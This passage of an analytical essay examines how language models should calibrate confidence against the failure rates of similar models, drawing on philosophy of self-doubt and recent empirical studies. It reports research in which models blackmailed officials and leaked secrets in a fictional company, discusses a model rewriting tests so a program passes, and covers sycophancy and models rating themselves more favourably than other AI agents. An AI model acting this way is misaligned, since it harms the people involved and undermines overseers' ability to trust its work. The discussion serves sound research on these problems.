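Evidential Calibration doesn't exempt the new model either. If the model correctly concludes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and expects to be right 80% of the time, it should be 80% confident however strong its evidence is, just as under Guess Calibration. Sliwa and Horowitz accept that Anton should be 60% confident in B whether the medical evidence supports it to degree 0.7 or 0.99. They point out that a mathematical proof supports its conclusion as strongly as possible, but people who have done a complex piece of mathematics still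 have as much reason as anyone to worry about mistakes.

### Whether the sound reasoner can tell

Anton may be able to tell that he is the one who reasoned well, even though Anna is just as sure of herself. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in discussing Descartes, who worried that he might be dreaming because dreamers often think they are awake. Williams replied that even if dreamers can't tell that they are dreaming, it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell that they are awake. Similarly, a woman reading a newspaper can tell that she hasn't fainted, even though she couldn't tell if she had.

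Dorst gives a numerical example of such an asymmetry. Good arguments in public debate tend to spread because they are good, while bad ones spread because they seem good. So he supposes that someone who hears a good argument should be 80% confident it is good, but someone who hears a bad one should be only 60% confident it is bad. The person who hears the good argument is in a better position to judge it, but should still allow a 20% chance that it is bad.

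Suppose a user asks two models who wrote an article. The first recalls the author correctly, and the second hallucinates a plausible name. The second can't tell that it is hallucinating, but the first may still be able to tell that it is remembering. Its answer may depend on a stored fact that the second model lacks, and this may make a difference that it can detect. A model that cites this difference isn't guilty of special pleading, because the difference may be relevant.

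But Williams's argument leaves open whether the first model *can* tell. It shows only that the other model's failure doesn't prove it can't. The argument is also more convincing against Descartes than against a class rate, because Descartes had only the possibility that he was dreaming, whereas researchers counted the 20 wrong answers behind the class rate. If researchers told the woman with the newspaper that one in five people who seemed to themselves to be reading a newspaper, just as she does, were really asleep, she could no longer just say that she was awake. She would have to point to something about her experience that the sleepers lacked. The model likewise needs a difference between its sound answers and its hallucinations, and researchers can test whether there is one.

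### A rule for those who are already right

Without such a difference, the advice to trust sound reasoning helps only models that are already right. Models that have reasoned badly will usually rate their reasoning as sound, so they will trust it too.

Titelbaum considers this objection by asking how Greg can know that he is the one who got the sum right. He replies that the right-reasons view is a conditional about what people should do if they have drawn the right conclusion, and isn't meant to help them determine whether they have. He compares it to the rule that if people ought to do something, they ought to take the steps it requires. That rule isn't wrong just because some people are mistaken about what they ought to do. If Ben misapplies the right-reasons view and sticks to his answer, the fault is his original mistake.

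This is a fair defence of the view as a standard for judging beliefs, which is how Titelbaum mainly intends it. But the new model has to decide how confident to be. Suppose all 100 answers come from models that try to follow the rule "be 99% confident if you reasoned well". If the 20 that are wrong also think they reasoned well, all 100 will state 99%, which gives a worse Brier score than stating the class rate. If all 100 had followed the rule correctly, the 20 would have found their mistakes and the score would be close to 0.

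The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an observation by Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield that helps explain why the two sides disagree. An ideally rational thinker would do better to ignore evidence that she is unreliable, because it predictably makes her less accurate by lowering her confidence in conclusions that her evidence supports. But thinkers who often make mistakes without noticing would do better to take it into account, and the failure rate of similar models is evidence that a model is this kind of thinker.

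Lasonen-Aarnio accepts much of this criticism but keeps her view about justification. She thinks people who ignore evidence of their own flaws are unreasonable, because they show a disposition that is bad for gaining knowledge or true beliefs. But she thinks a particular belief they keep in this way may still be justified.

Lasonen-Aarnio's *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* opens with an example that shows how a belief can fit the evidence even when it comes from a bad disposition. Lobelia is in a mountain hut in the Pyrenees, working through real forensic cases, and she evaluates one competently. Suppose she then gets evidence that she may have hypoxia, ignores it and stays sure of the culprit. Her belief still fits the forensic evidence. But someone disposed to ignore such warnings would also ignore them when hypoxia really had confused her, and would then be just as sure of the wrong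 suspect.

The same is true of a model. Its developers can't train it to stay 99% confident only when it is right unless it can tell when it is right. A model that ignores the class rate may be justified in believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the same habit will make it just as sure of a birth date it has made up.

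## The case for an exemption as large as a tested signal supports

A model may be unable to tell which of its own answers are sound, but researchers can test whether an internal signal, such as high confidence, helps separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They have already marked the 100 answers from earlier models and know which 80 were right, so they can count how often the signal came with right answers and how often with wrong ones. On this view, the new model may exempt an answer that comes with the signal from the earlier models' 20% failure rate, but only as far as those counts support.

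### How much a signal is worth

Suppose the signal came with 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 72 | 6 | 6/78 = 7.7% |
| Signal absent | 8 | 14 | 14/22 = 63.6% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 20/100 = 20% |

The same figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The model starts with the odds of error given by the class rate, 20 to 80. It multiplies them by the frequency of what it observes among wrong answers, divided by its frequency among right ones:

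- With the signal, the odds are (20/80) × (0.3/0.9) = 1/12. That is one wrong answer for every 12 right ones, or a 7.7% chance of error.
- Without the signal, the odds are (20/80) × (0.7/0.1) = 7/4, or a 63.6% chance of error.

If the signal had also appeared with 90% of the wrong answers, the model would multiply the odds by 1 and the chance of error would stay at 20%.

The 7.7% is the rate for a narrower class, the answers that come with the signal, so a model can cite it without special pleading or violating Independence.

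The adjusted chances of error must average to the overall rate, as they do here: 0.78 × 7.7% + 0.22 × 63.6% = 20%. So the model can exempt 78 of 100 answers only if it assigns a much higher chance of error to the other 22. If it used 7.7% where the signal was present but kept 20% where it was absent, its estimates would predict about 10 mistakes in 100 answers, but it would make 20.

The averaging also limits how much a very common signal can lower the chance of error. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and is sure of 95 and hesitates over 5. Even if all 5 are wrong, the other 15 mistakes are among the 95, so its error rate when it is sure is at least 15/95, or 15.8%.

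The chances of error with and without the signal must average to the model's own error rate, and the class rate is only an estimate of that rate until somebody tests the model. If the new model got 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the signal worked equally well, its chance of error would be 3.6% with the signal and 43.8% without it.

A single figure for reliability can mislead even when it is accurate. In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) objects that matching confidence to expected reliability relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. Suppose a model inspects 1,000 software functions, of which 10 have a security flaw, and judges 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 8 of the flawed functions and 198 of the safe ones. Its overall failure rate is 20%, but only 8 of its 206 flags, or about 4%, are right, so 80%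 confidence in a flag would be far too high.

This is a serious objection to applying one figure to every conclusion. Researchers can answer it by counting errors separately for flags and clearances, since only 2 of the 794 functions the model cleared have a flaw. Whether the model flagged or cleared a function is then another signal that outsiders have tested.

### Roush's calibration curve

Confidence comes in degrees, so a model can learn more from it than from a signal that is only present or absent. In *Second Guessing*, Roush develops a rule for adjusting confidence, using the example of an eyewitness who is 95% sure that the murderer was John and then hears that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident.

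The answer depends on how often people like her are right when they are 95% sure. Roush represents this with a *calibration curve*:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here q is a claim, P(q) is the thinker's confidence in it and PR is objective probability. The formula gives the objective probability, y, that q is true when the thinker is confident in it to degree x. A perfectly calibrated thinker has y equal to x at every level. Here is a possible curve for the 100 answers, with invented figures:

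| Initial confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 30% | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Roush's rule is to replace your stated confidence with the rate at which people that confident are right. If eyewitnesses who are 95% sure are right 70% of the time, the witness should become 70% sure that it was John. A model with the curve in the table should lower its confidence from 99% to 90%, keep it at 80%, and raise it from 30% to 40%. Its chance of error is then half the class rate on the 60 answers it was most confident in, and three times the class rate on the 15 it was least confident in.

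She derives the rule from the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis formulated. It requires people's confidence in a claim to match what they take its objective probability to be. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else about the toss, should be 50% confident in heads. For the witness, the derivation goes like this:

1. She is 95% sure that it was John.
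2. When she is 95% sure of such a thing, the objective probability that it is true is 70%.
3. So the objective probability that it was John is 70%.
4. By the Principal Principle, she should be 70% sure.

Getting to step 3 requires an extra assumption, because step 2 gives only a conditional probability. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) avoids this assumption by using a version of the principle that applies directly to conditional probabilities.

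The witness was 95% sure because she saw John's face, so she can't also cite what she saw as further evidence that the statistics leave out. In Roush's example of friends who disagree over a restaurant bill, someone who has used the evidence to reach a degree of confidence would be counting it twice if she cited it again in her own favour.

So the evidence about the question still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies. Under Guess Calibration, the two doctors who ate the suspect frittata both end up 60% confident, however sure they were before. Under Roush's rule, they would look up different points on the curve if Anton had been 95% sure and Anna only 70%. As Roush notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna could also follow this rule, although she couldn't follow Evidential Calibration. Roush's rule requires her to know how confident she is, but not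 which dose the evidence really favours.

The rule also lets Roush avoid the contradictions she found in other accounts of self-doubt. The laws of probability alone don't determine how a person's confidence must relate to objective probability. A witness who is 95% sure but thinks such witnesses are right 70% of the time violates the Principal Principle. She can still be coherent, though, as long as she is at least slightly uncertain about her own confidence or reliability. She can therefore acknowledge the mismatch and then correct it.

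Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues against both versions of the idea that confidence should match expected reliability. One makes calibration the only constraint on rational belief in many cases, and the other is unmotivated. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of rational belief, but it matters less to a user deciding whether to rely on a model's answer, who mainly needs to know how often such answers are wrong.

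### When the curve is uncertain

Few thinkers know their calibration curve. The pilot at high altitude doesn't know whether she has hypoxia, or which way it would bias her. Roush deals with this by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the pilot was 99% sure that she had enough fuel, and now thinks there is a 50% chance that her calculations are reliable. If they aren't, she has no idea what the right confidence would be, so she uses 50%, the average of everything from 0 to 100%. Her new confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%. If she thought there was a 30% chance that her calculations were reliable, her new confidence would be about 65%.

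The 50% makes sense for a yes-or-no question like the pilot's. A model that answers an open question, such as an official's birth date, can be wrong in hundreds of ways. If it is only guessing, its answer is much less than 50% likely to be right, so it should lower its confidence further than the pilot does.

After correcting its confidence from 99% to 90%, a model can ask whether the 90% needs correcting too, and so on. Roush says that the relevant record for the second correction covers only answers on which the model started at 99% and then corrected to 90%, not all answers it gave with 90% confidence. Each further correction needs a more specific record, with fewer cases in it. She suspects that the data often run out after a single correction, and then it is rational to stop. This also limits the regress that worried Lasonen-Aarnio, at least for doubts that come from track records.

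Another objection is that a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, by announcing the annual frequency of rain every day. Roush replies that her rule corrects each degree of confidence by its own record rather than rewarding a good calibration score, so a forecaster whose confidence varies in a useful way will keep most of that variation. But the rule can't create information, so if a model is equally sure of everything, the correction replaces its confidence with its overall success rate.

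### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

A signal may influence what a model believes but be unavailable when the model is asked to judge its own reasoning. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that such a model can do better by keeping some conclusions it judges unjustified.

In Agolli's example, an AI agent examines a software library's source code and soundly concludes that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this are usually defective, but points to no mistake. The agent's *self-assessment*, Agolli's term for the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. An obvious safeguard is a *veto*, under which the agent withdraws every conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

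Agolli agrees that withdrawing a conclusion is the best policy for an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. To show what changes when it can, he imagines 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning. The reasoning is defective in 900 of them, as the evaluator warned, and sound in the other 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a defective one loses one, and withdrawing either kind scores nothing. The agent has a signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones.

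| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

Keeping a conclusion is worthwhile if the signal is more than (1 − π)w / πv times as common in sound cases as in defective ones. Here π is the share of warned conclusions that are sound, v is the value of keeping a sound one, and w is the harm from keeping a defective one. With π = 0.1 and v = w, the threshold is 9. The signal is 19 times as common in sound cases, so it passes. A fairly good signal could still fail. If this one were present in 15% of the defective cases, it would be only about six times as common in sound ones, and the agent would score 95 − 135 = −40.

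Agolli then gives the self-assessment some evidence of its own, such as a fallible check of the reasoning, but no access to the signal. The self-assessment approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and favourable check | 38 | 1 |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 |
| Favourable check only | 2 | 19 |
| Neither | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 defective ones, so it is right 920 times in 1,000. But a veto makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. Nearly all the self-assessment's correct judgments are in the bottom row, where the agent would give up the conclusion anyway. The veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases in the row marked "Signal only", where it would make the agent give up 57 sound conclusions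 and 44 defective ones. This would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

The agent shouldn't ignore its doubts, though. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 that fail its self-assessment are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 that pass. Suppose the agent reports these conclusions to other investigators, with the same one point at stake in each report. It can also verify a conclusion first, for a deduction of 0.2 points, and withhold it if it is defective.

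- Reporting the 101 doubted conclusions unchecked earns 57 − 44 = 13 points. Verifying them earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8.
- Reporting the 39 approved conclusions unchecked earns 38 − 1 = 37 points. Verifying them earns 38 − 7.8 = 30.2.

The best policy is to keep all 140 conclusions but verify the ones the agent doubts. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment is a good reason to look again, but should force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's ability to separate sound reasoning from defective reasoning.

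Evidence for an exemption has to come from someone checking the agent's conclusions, because the conflict between those conclusions and its self-assessment doesn't show which is right. Agolli describes two groups of agents that each keep 140 of 1,000 warned conclusions, although their self-assessments reject all 1,000. In one group 95 of the 140 are sound, and in the other 45 are. Letting the self-assessments veto the conclusions would take the first group's score (sound conclusions kept minus unsound ones) from +50 to 0 and the second group's from −50 to 0. Neither the agents nor an observer who saw only what they kept and rejected could tell the groups apart.

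All these numbers are assumed, and Agolli doesn't claim that any existing model works this way. He says no study has measured a signal of *sound* reasoning. Studies of models' internal states have looked at whether answers are correct, but a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. They also haven't shown that a signal of soundness still guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while staying hidden from its self-assessment. A signal of correctness is enough for the 100 factual questions, and there is some evidence that models use one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, measured beforehand, predicts when it will decline to answer.

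Agolli proposes testing for the missing signal on investigations whose soundness researchers already know, including some that reached true conclusions through bad reasoning. The test should focus on conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, because a signal that works on warned conclusions in general may not work on these. In his example, 880 of the 940 rejected conclusions are defective, so the signal has to be more than 14.7 times as common among the sound ones as among the defective ones, instead of 9 times.

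### Who does the marking

Anton's perfect record was worthless because he marked his own work. A model's record of sticking to its answers is good evidence if somebody has checked those answers against the facts. Agolli points out that relying on such a record isn't bootstrapping.

Psychologists have used outcomes in this way to work out how much people should rely on what they know about themselves. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues had people compete in a trivia quiz and two listing tasks. The participants predicted their own scores, their rivals' scores and their chances of winning. The researchers used these predictions to calculate how much weight people gave to their own expected performance, and used the results to calculate how much weight would have made their forecasts most accurate.

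People usually know more about themselves than about a rival, so giving themselves some extra weight can be reasonable. The researchers found that this could improve one form of accuracy, but that people generally gave themselves too much weight, even though their self-knowledge was real. They couldn't have found the right amount without the results.

A signal that has passed a test may also stop working if developers train on it. Agolli cites a finding by David Africa and Hans Ting that when a model's own grades determine its rewards, the grades rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In the example of the 100 questions, the signal would start to appear with more of the wrong answers, so researchers would have to count again after any such training.

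The test also has to include enough wrong answers. The 7.7% chance of error came from 6 wrong answers with the signal. In another sample of 20 wrong answers from the same models, 3 or 10 could easily have had the signal, which would have made the chance of error 4% or 12%.

### What to do with the estimate

A 7.7% chance of error may be low enough for a pub quiz and far too high for a prescription. The model's estimate should be the same in both cases, but how it should act on that estimate depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

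Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a scoring system in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The table applies the rule to the 100 answers, where p is 92.3% with the signal and 36.4% without it:

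| Loss for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer if p is above | Score if the model answers everything | Score if it answers only with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 70 | 69 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 18 |
| 19 | 95% | −300 | −42 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, the model should answer everything, with or without the signal. If each mistake loses 9 points, a model that applied the 20% class rate to every answer would always abstain and score 0, missing the 18 points it could earn by using the signal. If each mistake loses 19 points, the model should always abstain, even though it is entitled to a large exemption on most of its answers.

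Models are poor at applying this rule themselves. According to Agolli, Wang and colleagues found that the confidence models express in words doesn't guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalty makes abstaining the best choice. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with prompts that stated how likely an answer had to be right for the model to give it. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than if they had always abstained.

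Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the stakes by moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. These are small models, but Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work by Adam Kalai and colleagues also scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining, even though they abstained more as the threshold rose.

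### Whether the measurement carries over

Moon instead applied the threshold outside the model, by asking each model if its answer was correct, adjusting the probability it gave against marked answers, and accepting the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. When the marked answers came from the same sets of questions as the test, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and scored clearly better than with the abstention instruction, but at 75% there was no clear difference.

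Then Moon corrected the probabilities using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the same correction to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had always abstained. When Moon applied a correction from PopQA to TriviaQA, the models were too cautious but still beat the abstention instruction at 50%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, got a similar result by training a separate checker to predict whether the model Qwen3-14B's answers were correct. On TriviaQA, filtering answers with the checker instead of the model's own corrected confidence raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

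The checker then judged answers to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without any new correction. Of the answers it rated more than 65% likely to be right, 46% were wrong. Of those it rated above 85%, 34% were wrong. On average it scored slightly worse than always abstaining. The automatic grading rejected some valid answers, but the score stayed just below zero after the researchers corrected the grades in a sample.

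The checker could still tell right answers from wrong ones on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. The main failure was in its calibration. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the new model moves to harder questions and gets half of them wrong, while the signal still appears with 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of error when the signal appears is then 25%. A model that kept using 7.7% would be far too confident, even though the signal still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

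Researchers can fix this by marking some of the new answers. In Moon's tests on one model, 100 marked questions were too few for the outside threshold to beat always abstaining at 75%, but 200 were enough. If the signal stops working, for example because the model is just as confident when it invents an obscure birth date as when it recalls a famous one, no correction can justify an exemption. The failure rate for questions of that kind then applies to the model.

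It is often uncertain whether a model's signal still works on unfamiliar questions. The model can then average over the possibilities, as Roush's pilot does. Suppose the failure rate on the new questions is still 20%, and the signal is equally likely to work as before or to be useless. The model's chance of error on an answer with the signal is then 0.5 × 7.7% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 14%, so it may claim roughly half the exemption it had on the questions where researchers tested the signal.

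## The case for setting statistics aside when the outcome is one's own choice

A tested signal can help a model estimate whether an answer is right, but some failures are actions, such as flattering a user, breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. Suppose a model has to make a program pass a set of tests and can't find an honest way to do it. It knows that models like it rewrite the tests 20% of the time in this position. Even if it concludes that it has a 20% chance of cheating, it still has to decide whether to cheat, and that figure gives it no reason to decide either way.

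### Deciding and predicting

*Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), the philosopher Richard Moran's summary of his 2001 book, describes this difference as one between theoretical and deliberative questions about oneself. People answer a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something about themselves, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up their minds. The same applies to beliefs. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about her own psychology.

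Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. He knows he has a history of giving in, and from that point of view his resolution is just a fact about his psychology, which may or may not be strong enough to hold. But if he waits to find out whether it will, he is no longer resolving anything.

Sartre called evading such demands bad faith. The gambler can do this by citing his record as an excuse to play, or by citing his resolution to avoid facing his record. A model that rewrote the tests and then said that models do this 20% of the time would be using the failure rate as an excuse, as the gambler does with his record.

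### Marrying while knowing the divorce rate

The philosopher Berislav Marušić asks what people should believe when they commit themselves to something at which many others fail. In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), he describes someone about to promise to stay with their spouse for life. They know the divorce rate, and nothing sets them apart from other equally committed couples. If they believe they will keep the promise, they believe something against the evidence. If they don't believe it, the promise seems insincere. Three plausible principles are in conflict:

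- If people have evidence that a claim is likely to be false, they should not believe it.
- A decision is serious only if the person believes they will carry it out.
- A promise is sincere only if the person believes they will keep it.

"Likely" doesn't have to mean more likely than not. Marušić says that if a train has a 66% chance of being on time, flatly believing it will be on time goes against the evidence.

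He gives up the first principle for matters that are up to the person concerned. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he argues that people's reasons for doing something that is up to them help determine whether they can rationally believe they will do it. The person getting married has excellent reasons to stay married, so they can rationally believe that they will. The wedding photographer should have doubts, because they have the same statistics but aren't making the decision.

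On his account, something is up to people if the only way they can fail at it is to stop trying. Quitting smoking is an example, because a smoker who keeps trying not to smoke doesn't light a cigarette. Getting into Yale Law School is not up to applicants in this sense, since they can do their best and still lose out to better candidates.

The difference matters even when the odds are the same. In Richard Marshall's interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić imagines someone who has an 80% chance of winning a place in a marathon by lottery, and an 80% chance of running it if she wins one. A bookmaker would multiply the two and put her chance of running at 64%. But she has to treat the two uncertainties differently, because she can sensibly make her decision to run depend on whether she gets a place, but not on whether she will run.

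This test excludes most of the failures on the 100 factual questions. A model can try its best to recall an official's birth date and still get it wrong, so it can't decide to be right. But it can decide not to answer, and not to rewrite the tests.

### Resolve does not remove the evidence

The statistics on quitting smoking already describe people who decided to quit. Marušić quotes a medical journal's report that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as 8 to 10, before they succeed. Many of them were presumably sincere every time. A doctor who knows everything the new quitter knows should expect a relapse, and it is hard to see why the quitter shouldn't. Marušić can't reply that a serious decision changes the odds, because he is discussing cases in which failure remains likely even after such a decision.

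His reply, developed in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*, is that people should use the evidence without basing a prediction on it. He tells Marshall that it would be stupid to ignore the chance of success when making decisions. People can instead treat the evidence as a measure of difficulty. A runner who learns that many people give up should ask whether the race is worth the effort and, if it is, train hard. Oxford University Press's *A crisis of commitment* (2015), a short statement of the argument, recommends choices that avoid temptation, but not predicting failure or planning for it.

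But knowing how hard something will be isn't always enough to decide what to do. Many people find it hard to climb ten flights of stairs but have no doubt that they will reach the top. A gambler deciding whether to pay to have casinos turn him away needs to consider how likely he is to go back, not just how hard he would find it to stay away. Similarly, a model deciding whether to ask the user to lock the test files needs to know how often models rewrite them.

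Other philosophers reject promising against the evidence. D'Cruz (2015) argues in *Promising to Try* that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić thinks a promise to "try to be faithful" rings hollow, because it suggests that something other than the speaker's own choices could get in the way. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but that people often have evidence that they will succeed where many others have failed. On that view, a good promise relies on an ordinary exemption, which requires evidence that the person making it is different from those who failed.

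Marušić's argument is most convincing as an account of how to make a decision, but it doesn't show that other people should rely on the result. Even on his view, the photographer should doubt that the marriage will last, and a user wondering whether to check a model's work is in much the same position. So a model that has decided not to cheat can't cite that decision as proof that nobody needs to check its work.

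### Good intentions make poor forecasts

An article in The Psychologist (2014) describes studies of how well people predict their own good behaviour. Psychologists asked people whether they would donate to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in an election, and how likely their peers were to do the same. People consistently said they were much more likely than their peers to do the right thing.

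People who expect to behave better than their peers can't all be right. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) examines whether they are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. Research of this kind suggests they are too charitable about themselves. According to The Psychologist, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

This is surprising, since people know far more about themselves than others do. A plausible explanation, from the forum post *Others' predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, is that people predicting their own future put too much weight on their intentions and plans, and too little on how things have turned out before. They know less about other people's intentions, so they have to rely more on what people generally do, a standard from which they in effect exempt themselves.

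Marušić could reply that someone who says "I would donate" may be expressing a resolution, and that people who fail to keep a resolution haven't necessarily made a bad prediction. But a charity that budgeted based on these statements would still run short of money.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

Early research on language models gave some hope that they could predict themselves better than outsiders could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to say what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then ran the model on the prompt to see if it was right. The main experiment worked like this:

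1. They trained one model, such as Llama 70B, on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.
2. They trained a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.
3. They asked both to predict the first model's behaviour on new sets of tasks, without reasoning in writing first.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. Even with more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

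In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model may internally simulate its response and then identify the property it was asked to predict.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to hints or to questions such as "Are you sure?", which was the test closest to misbehaviour. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama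 with 76.5%.

Later researchers questioned whether the advantage reflects self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, and that this alone could make one of them better at predicting itself. Testing pairs of models in both directions rules out general ability as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out these differences.

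### What models say and what they do

Models can also judge a situation well when asked about it and then act badly in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues put models from several developers in a fictional company, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals, then made those goals conflict with the company's plans. In some cases, models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors, although they had scored well on ordinary safety tests.

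Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared predictions with behaviour more systematically, using 12 models and nine sets of tests that covered flattery, cheating, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, among other things. They measured how often each model did something in various situations, and asked it to predict those rates. They also asked about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how closely several kinds of prediction tracked a model's behaviour across situations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match:

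| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
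| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves were no better than their answers about AI in general. The best predictor was in effect a class rate for each situation, which didn't involve asking anyone. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. Models also presented themselves favourably, giving estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when a high rate meant harmful behaviour.

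The class rate wasn't always a good guide. In one of the two tests of agents breaking policy, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with that of the model in question. The models' own reports didn't predict it either, with a correlation of 0.01. Blandfort and Pawar also cite other recent studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings. They argue that those studies don't show self-knowledge unless they check whether a general description of AI assistants would have predicted the behaviour equally well.

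A defender of the argument from choice might say that these models were deciding, not predicting. Llama 3.3 70B said that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time, which could be a statement of resolve. But for one of the subjects tested, Llama also said 0% when asked how often a capable AI assistant would do this, and it can't decide what other assistants do.

Training a model on its own record doesn't fully solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar found that this training could improve some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

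### Flattery that a model cannot simply decide against

A model may decide to be fair and still treat people differently. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured this in GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by comparing each model's answers with those it gave without the biasing information.

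Their first test had 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, each in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender. Adding these details moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 logits, measured as the log-odds of "yes". A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, its answers were even further from the ones it gave without those details, by an average of 9.24 logits. The instruction reduced some of the differences between groups, but the model was very bad at working out what it would have said without the details.

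The second test had 60 disputes, such as an argument between flatmates about cleaning. The researchers gave the models both sides of each dispute and varied which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user instead.

Showing the model what a copy of itself had said without the biasing information helped much more. In the first test, this removed any significant bias for or against a particular group. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79% of the time, but it did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A model might have good reasons to overrule its copy, but those reasons shouldn't depend on which side the user is on.

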